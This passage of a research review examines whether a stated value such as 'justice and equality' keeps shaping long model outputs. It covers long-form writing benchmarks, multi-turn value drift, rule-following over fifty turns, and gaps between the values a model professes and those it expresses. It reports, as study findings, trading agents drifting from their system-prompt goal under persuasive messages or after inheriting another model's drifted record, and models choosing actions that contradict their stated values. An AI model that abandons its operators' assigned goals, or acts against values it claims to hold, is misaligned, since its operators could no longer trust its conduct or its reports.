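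Some measures make a long list of instructions look even harder to follow because they count a reply as a success only if it satisfies every rule. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models almost never satisfied all the rules in a prompt once there were 80 of them. Even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in under 2% of its replies (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017). VOLTBench avoids this problem by counting individual successes.

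VOLTBench is harder than the town plan in one respect, because a model has to keep track of a list of 100 items, while "justice and equality" is a single instruction. The hard part of following a value statement is working out what it requires in each chapter, which VOLTBench does not test.

The remedy that He and colleagues propose also suggests that incomplete documents and poor content are separate problems. Their software raises the probability of the next section's title once the current section is long enough, and it prevents the model from ending the text before the last section. For the 100-section request, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 15,651 words with the software and 445 without it. An LLM judge told to disregard length gave both sets of texts the same average score, 86.7%. Making a model finish its plan may therefore do little to change how it treats each chapter's subject.

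### LongWeave

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LongWeave*, tried to make long tasks more realistic while keeping the answers checkable. Their method begins with the answer:

1. A program chooses something that a correct output must contain, called the *verifier*.
2. It generates source material and a *constraint* that lead to that answer.
3. The model receives the material and the constraint and writes the document.
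4. A program or an LLM judge checks the document against the verifier.

In the news-writing task, for example, the constraint is a statement of fact that breaks Associated Press style rules, and the verifier is the same fact in the correct style. The model has to write an article that includes the fact and corrects the style. The other six tasks include writing a biography from a list of facts, reporting on a sales table and repairing Python code. Each task has target lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

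None of the 23 models reached an average score above 55 out of 100, and scores fell as the documents grew longer.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | Average over all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 42.3 | 54.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.4 | 35.8 | 50.4 |
| o3-mini | 62.1 | 30.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 25.0 | 42.3 |

These models are from 2024 and early 2025. The decline may not be due to length alone, because a longer target also meant more facts to include, more questions to answer or more code to repair. Each task's score is the harmonic mean of its parts, which stays close to the lowest part. A document that scores 0.9 for coverage and 0.3 for style gets 0.45, so a low overall score can hide good work on some parts.

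Xiao and colleagues classified 1,233 failures in the outputs of one model, Qwen3-32B. The most common, at 30%, was following the easy parts of a request and ignoring the harder ones, which is the failure closest to neglecting a stated value. Gradual departure from the instructions as the text grew accounted for 14%, and missing facts for 13%. In another 17%, the model never finished its preliminary reasoning and had too little room left for the document. A reader may not recognise that such a document ended prematurely, because the text runs out before the model has had much chance to apply the instructions.

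The scores also depended on the judge. Xiao and colleagues had six models score the same outputs by Llama 3.1 8B. The scores ranged from 58 to 61 for the biographies, where the judge only has to check whether facts are present, and from 10 to 29 for the news articles, where it also has to decide whether the text follows general style rules. Judges would probably disagree at least as much about whether a transport chapter reflects the value of equality, because there are no set rules for deciding that.

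The method could still work for a town plan. The source material could show that the south side has the fewest cars and the longest journeys to a doctor, and the verifier could check that the plan puts the first clinic there. But whoever writes the verifier has to decide in advance what equality requires. The test would then measure whether the plan follows that interpretation, and a plan based on a different but defensible one would fail.

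### A theme as a stand-in for a value

The theme is the most like a value statement of VOLTBench's three constraints. A required first letter affects one word of a section, and the model can put a required keyword into almost any sentence without changing the rest. A theme should affect what happens throughout the section, and many different texts can satisfy it, so the model has to interpret it, as it would a value such as "equality".

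He and colleagues report that, as stories grew longer, models increasingly departed from the assigned themes and followed the direction of the preceding text. This fits the earlier finding that a model's own output influences what it writes next.

The likeness is limited, however, because a theme comes with the number of the section where it applies, whereas with a value statement the model must infer that, for example, a drainage chapter raises a question of equality. A value also guides choices within a subject instead of setting the subject, as a theme does. A chapter on the theme of justice could therefore pass a theme test and still be a case of superficial application.

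VOLTBench's themes are also random, so they can interrupt a story's plot. A value like equality seldom interrupts a town plan, and many models already favour equality by default. Models might therefore follow a value for longer than a random theme.

A plan may also contradict its own earlier decisions. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured contradictions in stories, such as changed facts or events in an impossible order. They set a minimum length so that models could not end their stories early. When the target rose from 3,000 to 6,000 words, the error score of Qwen3-32B rose from 0.47 to 1.20, but that of Grok-4-Fast fell from 1.39 to 0.48. With only 20 stories per model at each length, these differences may be due to chance. There is no clear evidence here that contradictions become more frequent over this range, which is some encouragement for putting important decisions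 in an outline.

### Plans with and without an equity instruction

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models*, give an example similar to the request for a town plan. They describe a series of prompts for a short essay on the future of urban life, written as a policy brief for a city council. With no added theme, the brief covered zoning, population forecasts, and social and economic factors. When the prompt also called for fiscal sustainability, the text shifted toward budgets and infrastructure investment. When the prompt instead asked the model to centre marginalised communities and suggest ways for residents to take part in government, the text emphasised equity and inclusive planning.

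This illustration is not a controlled test. Alpay and Alpay summarise each output in a sentence and report no repeated runs, placebo or scores for these prompts. The emphasis changed, but we can't tell from the example whether any money, building or service would have gone to different people. The equity prompt also explicitly asked for residents' participation, so the mention of participation in the brief shows only that the model followed a specific instruction.

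VOLTBench, LongWeave and MA-Bench measure how well models follow local instructions, include required facts or identify what a situation demands. None of them compares plans written with and without a value statement, so their evidence is indirect and can't establish how much stating "justice and equality" would change a long social plan.

MA-Bench does offer a way to score such a plan by its decisions. Experts could list the choices that matter before any model writes, such as whether the first clinic goes where journeys are longest and whether the plan says who pays for the flood wall. In MA-Bench, each requirement has a weight of 2, 5 or 9 according to its importance, and each harmful step has a penalty of 5 or 9. The score is

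S = (weights of requirements met − penalties for harmful steps) / weights of all requirements.

A plan that earned half of the available weight but lost a tenth of the available weight to penalties would score 0.4. Reporting the two parts separately would show whether a value statement led the model to consider more people or only to avoid harmful choices. The models tested on MA-Bench left out many requirements, and a typical brief also contained about four of the listed mistakes.

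Experts would still disagree sometimes. Four military planners who checked the same MA-Bench briefs had an agreement score of only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts would probably find it no easier to agree on questions of justice than on military requirements.

The experiment would also have to control the length of the plans. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that scores had a rank correlation with length of 0.70 without a word limit and 0.26 with one. If a value statement made the model write more, the plan could meet more of the requirements just because it included more material. A placebo of the same length as the statement would not prevent this, because it only equalizes the length of the prompts. Setting the same word limit for each chapter in every condition would make the comparison fairer.

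## Repeated measurement: conversations and agent runs

Chapters on housing and drainage are hard to compare because the model has different choices to make in each. Conversations avoid much of this difficulty because researchers can ask similar questions at every turn, change their order from run to run, and score each answer for the same value. In some agent runs, the model faces the same decision at every step, such as which shares to buy. Researchers can use such measurements to find when an opening statement loses influence and what influences the model instead.

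### A value stated in the first of 100 turns

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) began conversations with two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, by telling them to be a person who either strongly valued benevolence or strongly rejected it. The models then answered 100 questions from a values questionnaire, one per turn, without another prompt about benevolence. The researchers ran each version 50 times with the questions in random order, so on average the early and late turns cover the same mix of subjects.

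An LLM judge ranks each answer among five reference texts whose strength on the value is already known. The *Plackett-Luce model* converts the rankings into a score. It gives each text i a strength θᵢ, and the probability that text i ranks first of the six is e^(θᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(θₖ) over all six. The same rule applies to second place among the remaining five, and so on. After three rankings, the researchers find the strength θ for the answer that makes the observed orders most probable and convert it to a scale from −10 to 10. Asking judges for a number directly is less reliable. When several models rated the same texts on this scale, their highest and lowest ratings were 7.1 points apart on average, compared with 2.8 points for scores from rankings.

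In both versions, the answers gradually moved back toward neutral over the 100 turns. The rejection of benevolence faded slightly faster than the support for it. Kim and colleagues plot the decline in blocks of 20 turns but don't estimate its rate, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

"Neutral" may have been the models' default on these questions. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues found that answers given without a stated value were close to neutral on questions that had little to do with the value being measured, and leaned to one side on relevant questions. Many of the 100 questions probably had little to do with benevolence. If a plan's later chapters also return to the model's default, they may show a moderate concern for equality rather than indifference.

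The study covers one value and two mid-sized models, and Gemma 3 27B was also the judge, so it graded some of its own answers. But the comparison is a good one because the two versions differ only in the first turn, so any gap between them at turn 100 is due to that turn's continuing influence.

Kim and colleagues also measured how far ten models move from their defaults in single replies. Values that a model already endorses strongly, such as security, mostly moved down because they had little room to rise. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed close to their defaults on benevolence and universalism even when the prompt told them to reject these values strongly, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a long way. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to play a person who rejects the well-being of those close to them. Some models may therefore refuse, or change little, in an experiment that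 compares "justice and equality" with an opposing value.

### Ten turns with a user who disagrees

A user who keeps talking can also push the model toward other values. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio and colleagues had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, play that user over ten turns. The assistants were Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B.

The conversations concern two trade-offs from Schwartz's theory, universalism against power and self-direction against security, with five scenarios for each. In one scenario, an official could use institutional authority to approve a development that brings economic growth, or consider the concerns of the residents it would affect. This is similar to a decision in the town plan.

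Each scenario has seven conditions. In the first, neither side has an assigned value. In two others, only the user pushes for one of the values. In the remaining four, the researchers also steer the assistant toward a value, either the same as the user's or the opposite. They steer it in four ways:

- a system prompt that names the value
- the same prompt with corrections when the assistant drifts
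- a vector added to the model's hidden states, which shifts them toward the value
- a version of this that adjusts the vector's strength to the current state

The three conditions without steering need one set-up each, and the other four need one for each of the four methods, which makes 3 + 4 × 4 = 19 set-ups. With ten scenarios and three models, that gives 570 configurations, each run five times.

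### How the study reads a value

Liscio and colleagues don't ask a judge to score the replies for values. They use a *probe*, a small model that reads a property from another model's hidden states. The probe computes

s = Wh + b,

where h is the hidden state at the last token of the conversation so far, and s is a list of ten scores, one for each Schwartz value. The researchers fitted W and b to about 54,000 labelled texts. They then standardise the scores and subtract one value from its opposite:

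Aₜ = z(universalism) − z(power).

A positive Aₜ means that the conversation leans toward universalism at turn t.

The probe is only moderately accurate. Given one text that expresses universalism and one that doesn't, it ranks them correctly 75% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 73% to 78% for power. It is worse at measuring how strongly a text expresses a value. Its scores have a rank correlation with the labels of about 0.6 for universalism but only 0.24 to 0.30 for power. The researchers did not check the probe against people's judgements of these conversations. A change in Aₜ also doesn't show which of the two values changed.

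The results on user pressure have another weakness. The hidden state at the last token reflects the whole conversation, including the user's messages, so if a user keeps arguing for power, the probe may partly detect the user's argument instead of the assistant's position.

### Default values and user pressure

Without any assigned values, all three models favoured universalism over power and self-direction over security. The preference for universalism was weaker, and in Qwen and the larger Llama it was small compared with the differences between scenarios. So a model can favour universalism on average and still favour power in a particular scenario.

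When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant's scores shifted toward that value. Pressure toward power moved the average from universalism to power, but pressure toward security did not overturn the stronger default of self-direction. For Qwen and the smaller Llama, steering the assistant toward the value the user already favoured added little.

When the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, the average ended on the side of the model's default in 39 of 48 cases. Whether the user or the steering was on that side made no consistent difference. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the default determines which side prevails. A simpler possible explanation is that the two pushes were similar in strength and roughly cancelled out, leaving the conversation near its default.

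### Effects that fade or reverse

Aₜ changed a lot over the ten turns, which the average doesn't show. This table shows the change from the first turn to the tenth for universalism and power, with an ordinary system prompt as the only steering method. Positive numbers indicate movement toward universalism.

| System prompt | User pushes for | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
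| none | nothing | +0.97 | +0.51 | −0.01 |
| none | universalism | +1.09 | +1.04 | +0.80 |
| none | power | +0.39 | +0.18 | −0.24 |
| universalism | universalism | +1.18 | +0.36 | +0.14 |
| universalism | power | +0.77 | +0.38 | −0.84 |
| power | power | +0.41 | +1.15 | +0.94 |
| power | universalism | +1.30 | +1.44 | +1.53 |

When the system prompt promoted power, every model moved toward universalism, even if the user was also pushing for power. The smaller Llama moved toward power for the first three or four turns, then reversed and was on the universalism side by turn 7. If the test had stopped after turn 3, the prompt would have appeared to work on this model.

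But the first row shows that two of the models moved toward universalism with no values assigned. Isolating how much the system prompt's effect faded therefore requires subtracting the change in the matching conversation without that prompt. This is the same calculation as dₙ − d₁ for the town plan. For the larger Llama with a power prompt and a power user, the result is 0.94 − (−0.24) = 1.18, so the prompt's push toward power weakened by 1.18 over the conversation. For Qwen in the same condition, the result is 0.41 − 0.39 = 0.02, which shows no sign of fading.

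By this measure, the power prompt lost influence in five of the table's six comparisons and hardly changed in the sixth. The universalism prompt lost influence in three and gained some in the other three. Its influence fell by about 0.6 in the larger Llama, whichever value the user favoured, and rose slightly in Qwen. Prompts that agree with the default therefore seem to keep more of their influence, though not in every model. Each figure is an average over 25 conversations that varied widely, so the small differences may be due to chance.

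The same subtraction changes how to interpret a case from the other trade-off. With a system prompt for self-direction and a user who favoured security, Qwen began at 2.10 and dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn. The ten-turn average was still positive, so the prompt appeared to have worked. From the first turn to the last, the score fell by 1.96 with the system prompt and by 1.18 with the same user and no system prompt, so more than half of the fall was not due to the prompt fading.

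The effect of steering the hidden states faded less, but steering often ruined the text. When the researchers pushed the smaller Llama toward universalism with a fixed vector, the replies fell into repetitive loops, and their coherence score dropped from about 93 out of 100 to below 25. The values in such text look unusually steady because the probe is scoring nearly the same sentences each time, so a steady score alone doesn't show that a model is maintaining a value.

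### A user who states equality

These models already lean toward "justice and equality", so the effect of stating that value is less likely to reverse as the text grows, but also harder to detect. Qwen, for example, moved 0.97 toward universalism with no values assigned and 1.18 when both the system prompt and the user favoured it.

Most people also put their values in their own message rather than in a system prompt, so the conditions in which only the user has a value are the closest match. All of these conversations begin with the same first message, so differences in the table's first three rows are differences at the last turn. By then, user pressure toward universalism had raised Aₜ by 0.12 in Qwen, 0.53 in the smaller Llama and 0.81 in the larger one, compared with no pressure. Pressure toward power had lowered it by 0.58, 0.33 and 0.23, respectively.

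But that user argued for the value in every message, while the person who wants a town plan states equality once. The study is more informative about what happens after the first draft. If the user then sends eight messages about attracting investors and reducing costs, the model may move toward those concerns, and a default in favour of equality may not be enough to stop it. OpenAI's rules would call for some of this shift, since a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts, so the model may be following the newer requests rather than forgetting the original value.

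### Rules over fifty turns

Fading is easier to measure with checkable constraints, because a judge can decide at each turn whether the reply complies. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected 1,446 constraints from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns," and simulated users asking everyday questions in conversations of 50 turns. A turn counts as a success only if the reply meets every constraint in force. Of the eleven models tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best.

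| Constraints | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given in the first turn | 26% | at most 12% |
| Three, all given in the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

Part of the 63% comes from how replies are counted, because a reply has to meet one constraint at the start of the conversation and three at the end. But timing also matters. As soon as the third constraint arrived, accuracy fell below that of conversations in which all three had applied from the start.

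The software dropped the oldest text once a conversation became too long for a model, so some early constraints may have disappeared from the context. This can't be the whole explanation, because average accuracy also fell by 27% in another set of conversations, where constraints changed at random points and no active constraint was more than 15 turns old.

When a new constraint replaced the old one every ten turns, accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, then fell again, often faster than before. Models can therefore still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation. They mostly lose accuracy on older instructions, which is one reason to test reminders.

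Canaverde and colleagues excluded constraints that concern content, that judges disagree on, or that models already satisfy without being told. "Treat justice and equality as axioms" would probably have failed all three filters. The instruction's influence could fade as fast as the pronoun rule's without visibly changing the output, because the model's default may already include equality.

### Recalling a rule and following it

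A model that breaks an old rule may have lost track of it, or may still be able to repeat it but fail to apply it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, distinguish these cases by copying the conversation just before a test. In one copy, the model answers the next request and a judge checks the reply. In the other, the researchers ask the model to list its active instructions. Because the copies are separate, this question can't remind the model to follow the rule in the reply being judged.

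The study covered seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus, the standard and mini versions of GPT-5.4, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4. Each model took 125 tests between the third and twelfth turns, on rules about numbers, formats, conditions, remembered facts and personas. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures. The other models could still state the rule in 27 of their 32 failures.

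A longer test covered turns 12, 30 and 50 for the six models other than Gemini. At turn 50, the models could still state every numerical rule but broke the rules in five of 24 tests, a compliance rate of 79.2%. All five violations involved rules that required the model to count something in its own reply, such as its words. The models may therefore have tried to follow the rules and miscounted, rather than neglected them.

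The figure of 70 out of 79 probably overstates the gap between recall and compliance. A reply failed the main test if it broke the rule or if it answered the user's request badly, so some of the "violations" may have followed the rule. Zhu and Yuan also scored 70 further replies on compliance alone, and the result looks quite different:

| | Followed the rule | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Could state the rule | 47 | 3 |
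| Could not state the rule | 10 | 10 |

Here, models followed a rule without stating it more often than the reverse. Most of these cases came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed the rule in six of its ten replies but stated it only once, and in at least one case refused to state it. Asking a model about its instructions therefore also tests whether it will disclose them.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about these results. GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the tested models, although two other judges agreed with it on more than 90% of a sample. GPT-5.4 mini has an overall score of 98.4% in one table, but its scores for the five kinds of rule average 89%.

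After writing the town plan, a model can probably repeat that the user wanted justice and equality, and it may do so in the introduction to every chapter. This is evidence that the statement is still accessible, but whether the budget reflects those values has to be checked separately. Equality also resembles the counting rules, because applying it requires the model to keep track of who has received what across many chapters. The model can fail at this even when the stated values still influence what it writes.

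### Agents choosing between profit and emissions

In an agent run, researchers can measure what a model does with money, whereas conversations mostly record what it says. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gives the agent the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each share advances one of these goals and sets back the other.

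Over 30 trading quarters, the agent receives news reports and e-mails that favour the competing goal. An agent told to cut emissions, for example, reads about rival funds with higher profits. The messages never tell it outright to change its goal. Let φ₀ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests according to its goal without this pressure, and φ₁ the share with it. The drift score is

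drift = φ₀ − φ₁,

or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that goes from 80% to 60% gets a score of 0.2. The run without pressure serves as the control, so an agent that never understood its goal doesn't count as one that drifted.

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A stronger prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to use its whole budget and ignore the other objective. The stronger prompt reduced drift significantly in every case and nearly eliminated it in most.

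The plain wording is closer to a value statement. The strong wording adds emphasis and also specifies what to do when the two goals conflict. That may explain why it helped here, while rewriting the coding agents' values as duties did not make openness work better. Calling equality an "axiom" adds emphasis but doesn't settle whether a model should give up a new business park for the sake of a poorer district.

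Agents given a profit goal drifted from it more easily than agents given an emissions goal. This fits a default preference for reducing emissions, but Arike and colleagues note that the two versions also used different messages, some of which may have been more persuasive. While designing the experiment, they found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness or to avoiding harm. For example, an e-mail arguing that higher profits would help pensioners was more effective than a blunt demand. A plan's commitment to equality might similarly weaken in favor of another good cause rather than open self-interest.

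In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. All four models drifted more when the first phase was longer. GPT-4o mini already drifted considerably after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, over three times the length of the town plan.

Agents were worse at selling the old shares than at choosing new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost nothing that conflicted with its goal but kept more and more of what it already owned. A town plan could fail in the same way if it put every new clinic where people need it most but left an unfair bus subsidy in place, and someone who checked only the new projects would miss the subsidy.

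Arike and colleagues also tested whether distance from the system prompt causes drift. They replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. In nearly all cases, drift was much lower than after a real first phase. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of replies replaced. They conclude that agents drift mainly because they continue the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this is only suggestive. An agent that imitates random strings can't trade, so it gets a high drift score without adopting another goal.

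### Inherited drift

Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit experiment with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a strong version of the goal. All five showed almost no drift over 30 quarters, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini. Each one received the record of a run in which the older model had abandoned profit for lower emissions, and continued it for ten quarters under the same system prompt. The drift score here depends on what the fund currently holds:

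drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right holdings − wrong holdings) / total budget.

If the agent has invested everything, this is the share held in the wrong companies. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually increased the drift they had inherited. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

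When GPT-4o mini's record included 32 quarters of pursuing a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old shares. They evidently understood the goal but had trouble correcting earlier decisions.

A model's own record can have the same effect as another model's. In another test, each agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude switched reliably, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The new goal was at the top of the context, where a value statement would be, but the 15 quarters of earlier decisions influenced two of the models more than the new goal did.

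How well a model followed the system prompt over a contradictory user did not predict how well it resisted inherited drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini did both well. Qwen3-235B was next best at following the system prompt but readily inherited drift. The Gemini models rarely followed the system prompt in that test but were often more resistant to drift. For some models, it also mattered how explicit the prompt was. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt said that the whole budget, including shares already held, had to serve the goal.

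Menon and colleagues ran a similar experiment in an emergency room, where the agent must put insured patients first while messages and deaths in the queue give it reasons to treat the most severe cases first. They report that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting. The trading results are therefore a warning about a possible failure but don't predict how often it would occur in a town plan.

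The most direct parallel is a user who pastes in an old plan that favours the north side, writes "Treat justice and equality as axioms" above it and asks for the remaining chapters. The inherited chapters could outweigh the statement. When the model writes the whole plan itself, the statement comes before the first decision, so the earlier chapters are more likely to be fair. If they aren't, a model that writes straight through can't go back and move the clinic, whereas a trading agent can sell its old shares in the next quarter.

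### Why turns are not chapters

None of these studies gives a rate of decay that applies to a single long plan. If a stated value lost half its effect over 40 turns, those turns would include 40 messages from someone else, each of which could introduce a new subject, a new request or an argument against the value. A model that writes a plan in one reply reads only one message and its own text.

The breaks between replies may also matter. In a small test by Li and colleagues, attention to the system prompt fell mainly at these breaks, so conversations could exaggerate how fast a statement's influence fades in a plan. They could also understate it, because each new question gives the model an occasion to return to its instructions, whereas nothing interrupts a plan that has started to favour one district.

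An experiment could separate these causes by having a model write the same town plan in three ways, each with and without the value statement. In the first, the model writes all the chapters in one reply. In the second, it writes one chapter per reply, and the user only says "Continue." In the third, the user's messages also pass on letters from investors who want lower taxes. If the statement's effect on the last chapter is the same in the first two versions, the breaks between replies make little difference. Any further weakening of the effect in the third version would come from the pressure in the letters.

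## Text analysis: values professed, values expressed and superficial application

A plan is text, so researchers can also look for a value's influence by labelling the values in what a model writes. They usually compare the values a model *professes*, which it names when asked what it favours, with the values it *expresses*, which its advice or choices serve. The difference is called the *value-action gap*, a term from psychology. For example, a person might support recycling but throw everything into one bin.

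Most of these studies test values that the model professes. A user who writes "Treat justice and equality as axioms" is imposing values, which a model might follow more or less closely than its own. The results are therefore better evidence on whether a model's talk about a value predicts its decisions than on how well value statements in a prompt shape its output.

### Stated agreement and chosen actions

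In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) combined 12 countries with 11 topics to get 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria. In each setting, they asked seven models to say whether they agreed with each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory. In a separate task, the models chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. Each model contradicted its stated position in between 14% and 19% of its 7,392 choices.

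The direction of the contradictions differed by model. In 82% of its mismatches, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with a value and then chose the action against it, the failure that would worry a user who cares about equality. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always did the reverse, rejecting a value and then choosing the action that served it. Shen and colleagues also report F1 scores, which look much worse, ranging from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. But these scores measure only how well a model's rejections of values match its rejections of actions. Rejections were a minority of responses, and random choices would have scored about 0.3.

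Choosing between two ready-made actions is very different from writing advice. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer by starting from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. For each post, two language models wrote possible actions, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models then chose among four actions at a time and filled in a standard values questionnaire. The correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its choices averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests.

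Each of these correlations compares only ten values, so a figure this low is hard to distinguish from no relationship. The similar result for people suggests that questionnaires and choices partly measure different things, for people and models alike. Either way, a model's statement that it cares about equality is weak evidence of what it will recommend.

### VALDI: professed values and written advice

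In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had models write their own advice. Their test, VALDI, contains 4,941 requests that GPT-4o rewrote from 1,194 situations in earlier datasets, removing words that name a value so that the model has to infer which values are at stake. In one request, a person asks whether to warn stores about a failing corn crop, although the warning could crash prices.

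Each model did three tasks for each request:

1. It stated whether advice to this person should encourage each of the ten Schwartz values (+1), stay neutral (0) or discourage it (−1).
2. It answered the person directly.
3. It wrote four steps of reasoning and then an answer.

The prompts for the second and third tasks defined the ten values but did not tell the model which ones to follow.

An LLM judge then labelled the answers, with one model identifying which values were present and another deciding whether the text encouraged or discouraged them. On 240 examples, the judge's agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two people agreed with each other more closely, scoring 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 once they also labelled the text's stance. The judge is good enough for averages over thousands of answers, but anyone using it on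 a single town plan should expect mistakes.

The alignment score compares the labels from the first task with those in the answer. It is the average of three F1 scores, one for each label:

alignment = (F1₊₁ + F1₀ + F1₋₁) / 3.

The table shows the results for four models on the same 500 requests.

| Model | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
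| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All four models did better than chance, so their professed values predict something about their advice. Reasoning lowered the scores of three models and raised that of Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four. GPT-4o also answered the full set of 4,941 requests, scoring 0.451 without reasoning and 0.422 with it. Rakshit and colleagues call the pattern *pseudo-deliberation*, meaning reasoning that appears principled but doesn't bring the answer closer to the professed values. However, the reasoning followed a fixed four-step procedure in the prompt, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

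Each label counts equally toward the score, however rare it is, so a score of 0.45 does not mean that an answer matched 45% of the professed values. GPT-4o labeled universalism as a value that advice should discourage in only 0.1% of the requests, or about five, yet that label makes up a third of the universalism score. That score was 0.417 for direct answers and 0.352 for answers given after reasoning.

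A second measure is easier to interpret. If vₖ is the model's professed label for value k and aₖ is the label of its answer, the distance between them is

D = (1/20) Σ |vₖ − aₖ|,

where the sum runs over the ten values. The divisor is 20 because each value can differ by at most 2. GPT-4o's average distance was 0.169 for direct answers and 0.179 after reasoning, or about 3.4 and 3.6 steps per request. One step might mean that the model wanted to encourage universalism but left it out of its answer. Reasoning therefore made the gap wider by only about a fifth of a step.

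Both measures count silence about a value as neutrality. GPT-4o favored encouraging about four of the ten values in an average request, and a short piece of advice may not have room for all four, which may explain some of the gap. Lack of space is a less likely explanation when a value is missing from a forty-page plan.

### From reasoning to answer

VALDI also tracks which values get lost between the reasoning and the answer. Let Rᵢ be 1 if a value appears in the reasoning for request i and 0 if it doesn't, and let Sᵢ be the same for the answer. The *survival* rate is

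survival = Σ RᵢSᵢ / Σ Rᵢ,

the share of the requests with the value in the reasoning that also have it in the answer. *Suppression* is the remaining share, where the value appears in the reasoning but not in the answer.

Universalism appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning for 1,655 requests and in the answers to 840 of them (51%). Only security (68%) and self-direction (55%) carried over from reasoning to answer more often, while power and stimulation each did so 17% of the time. Universalism almost never appeared in an answer if it was missing from the reasoning. For the town plan, this suggests that it helps if the model considers equality before it writes a chapter, but that the chapter might still leave it out about half the time.

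Suppression isn't always a failure, because a model may rightly leave a person's wish for status out of its advice after considering it. Some apparent suppression may also come from the judge missing a value that is in the answer. Survival is a weak test, since a value counts as surviving if the answer mentions it at all, even to argue against it.

### Values that come from the user

Huang, Qin and colleagues ran one of the few tests of values that the prompt assigns. They asked four models to pick the action that best fitted a named value, and the models were right 88.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models were less accurate when they had to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, which is closer to a value statement. Accuracy fell most in Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for achievement.

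These drops are small, and the main result, that models can usually connect a named value with an action, is good news for the user of the town plan. But the researchers had prepared each action to express exactly one value, while a planner has to come up with the actions, most of which affect several values at once.

Medical cases provide more evidence that decisions can depend on values rather than on wording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) rewrote the sentences that expressed values in each case. Even when the rewriting changed every word but kept the meaning, three leading models changed their decisions in fewer than 9% of cases, compared with 3% when given the same text again. Their decisions did change when the rewriting changed the values. In these cases, as in the Reddit questions, the values were right next to the decision.

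Users can also convey values through examples, such as passages from plans they admire. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what models learn from examples in which a value always appears with a superficial feature. A model might see 20 choices in which a user prefers a just, formally worded option to an informally worded one that serves another value. It must then predict whether the user would choose a just but informal option or a formal one that serves the other value.

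Nine models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Explicitly telling them to follow the value raised the rate somewhat, but it stayed below 50%. The examples fit the value and the style equally well, so a model that follows the style isn't making a logical error. Still, a model given three admired plans and no statement of values may learn more about the plans' tone than about their concern for poorer districts.

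### Short and long answers

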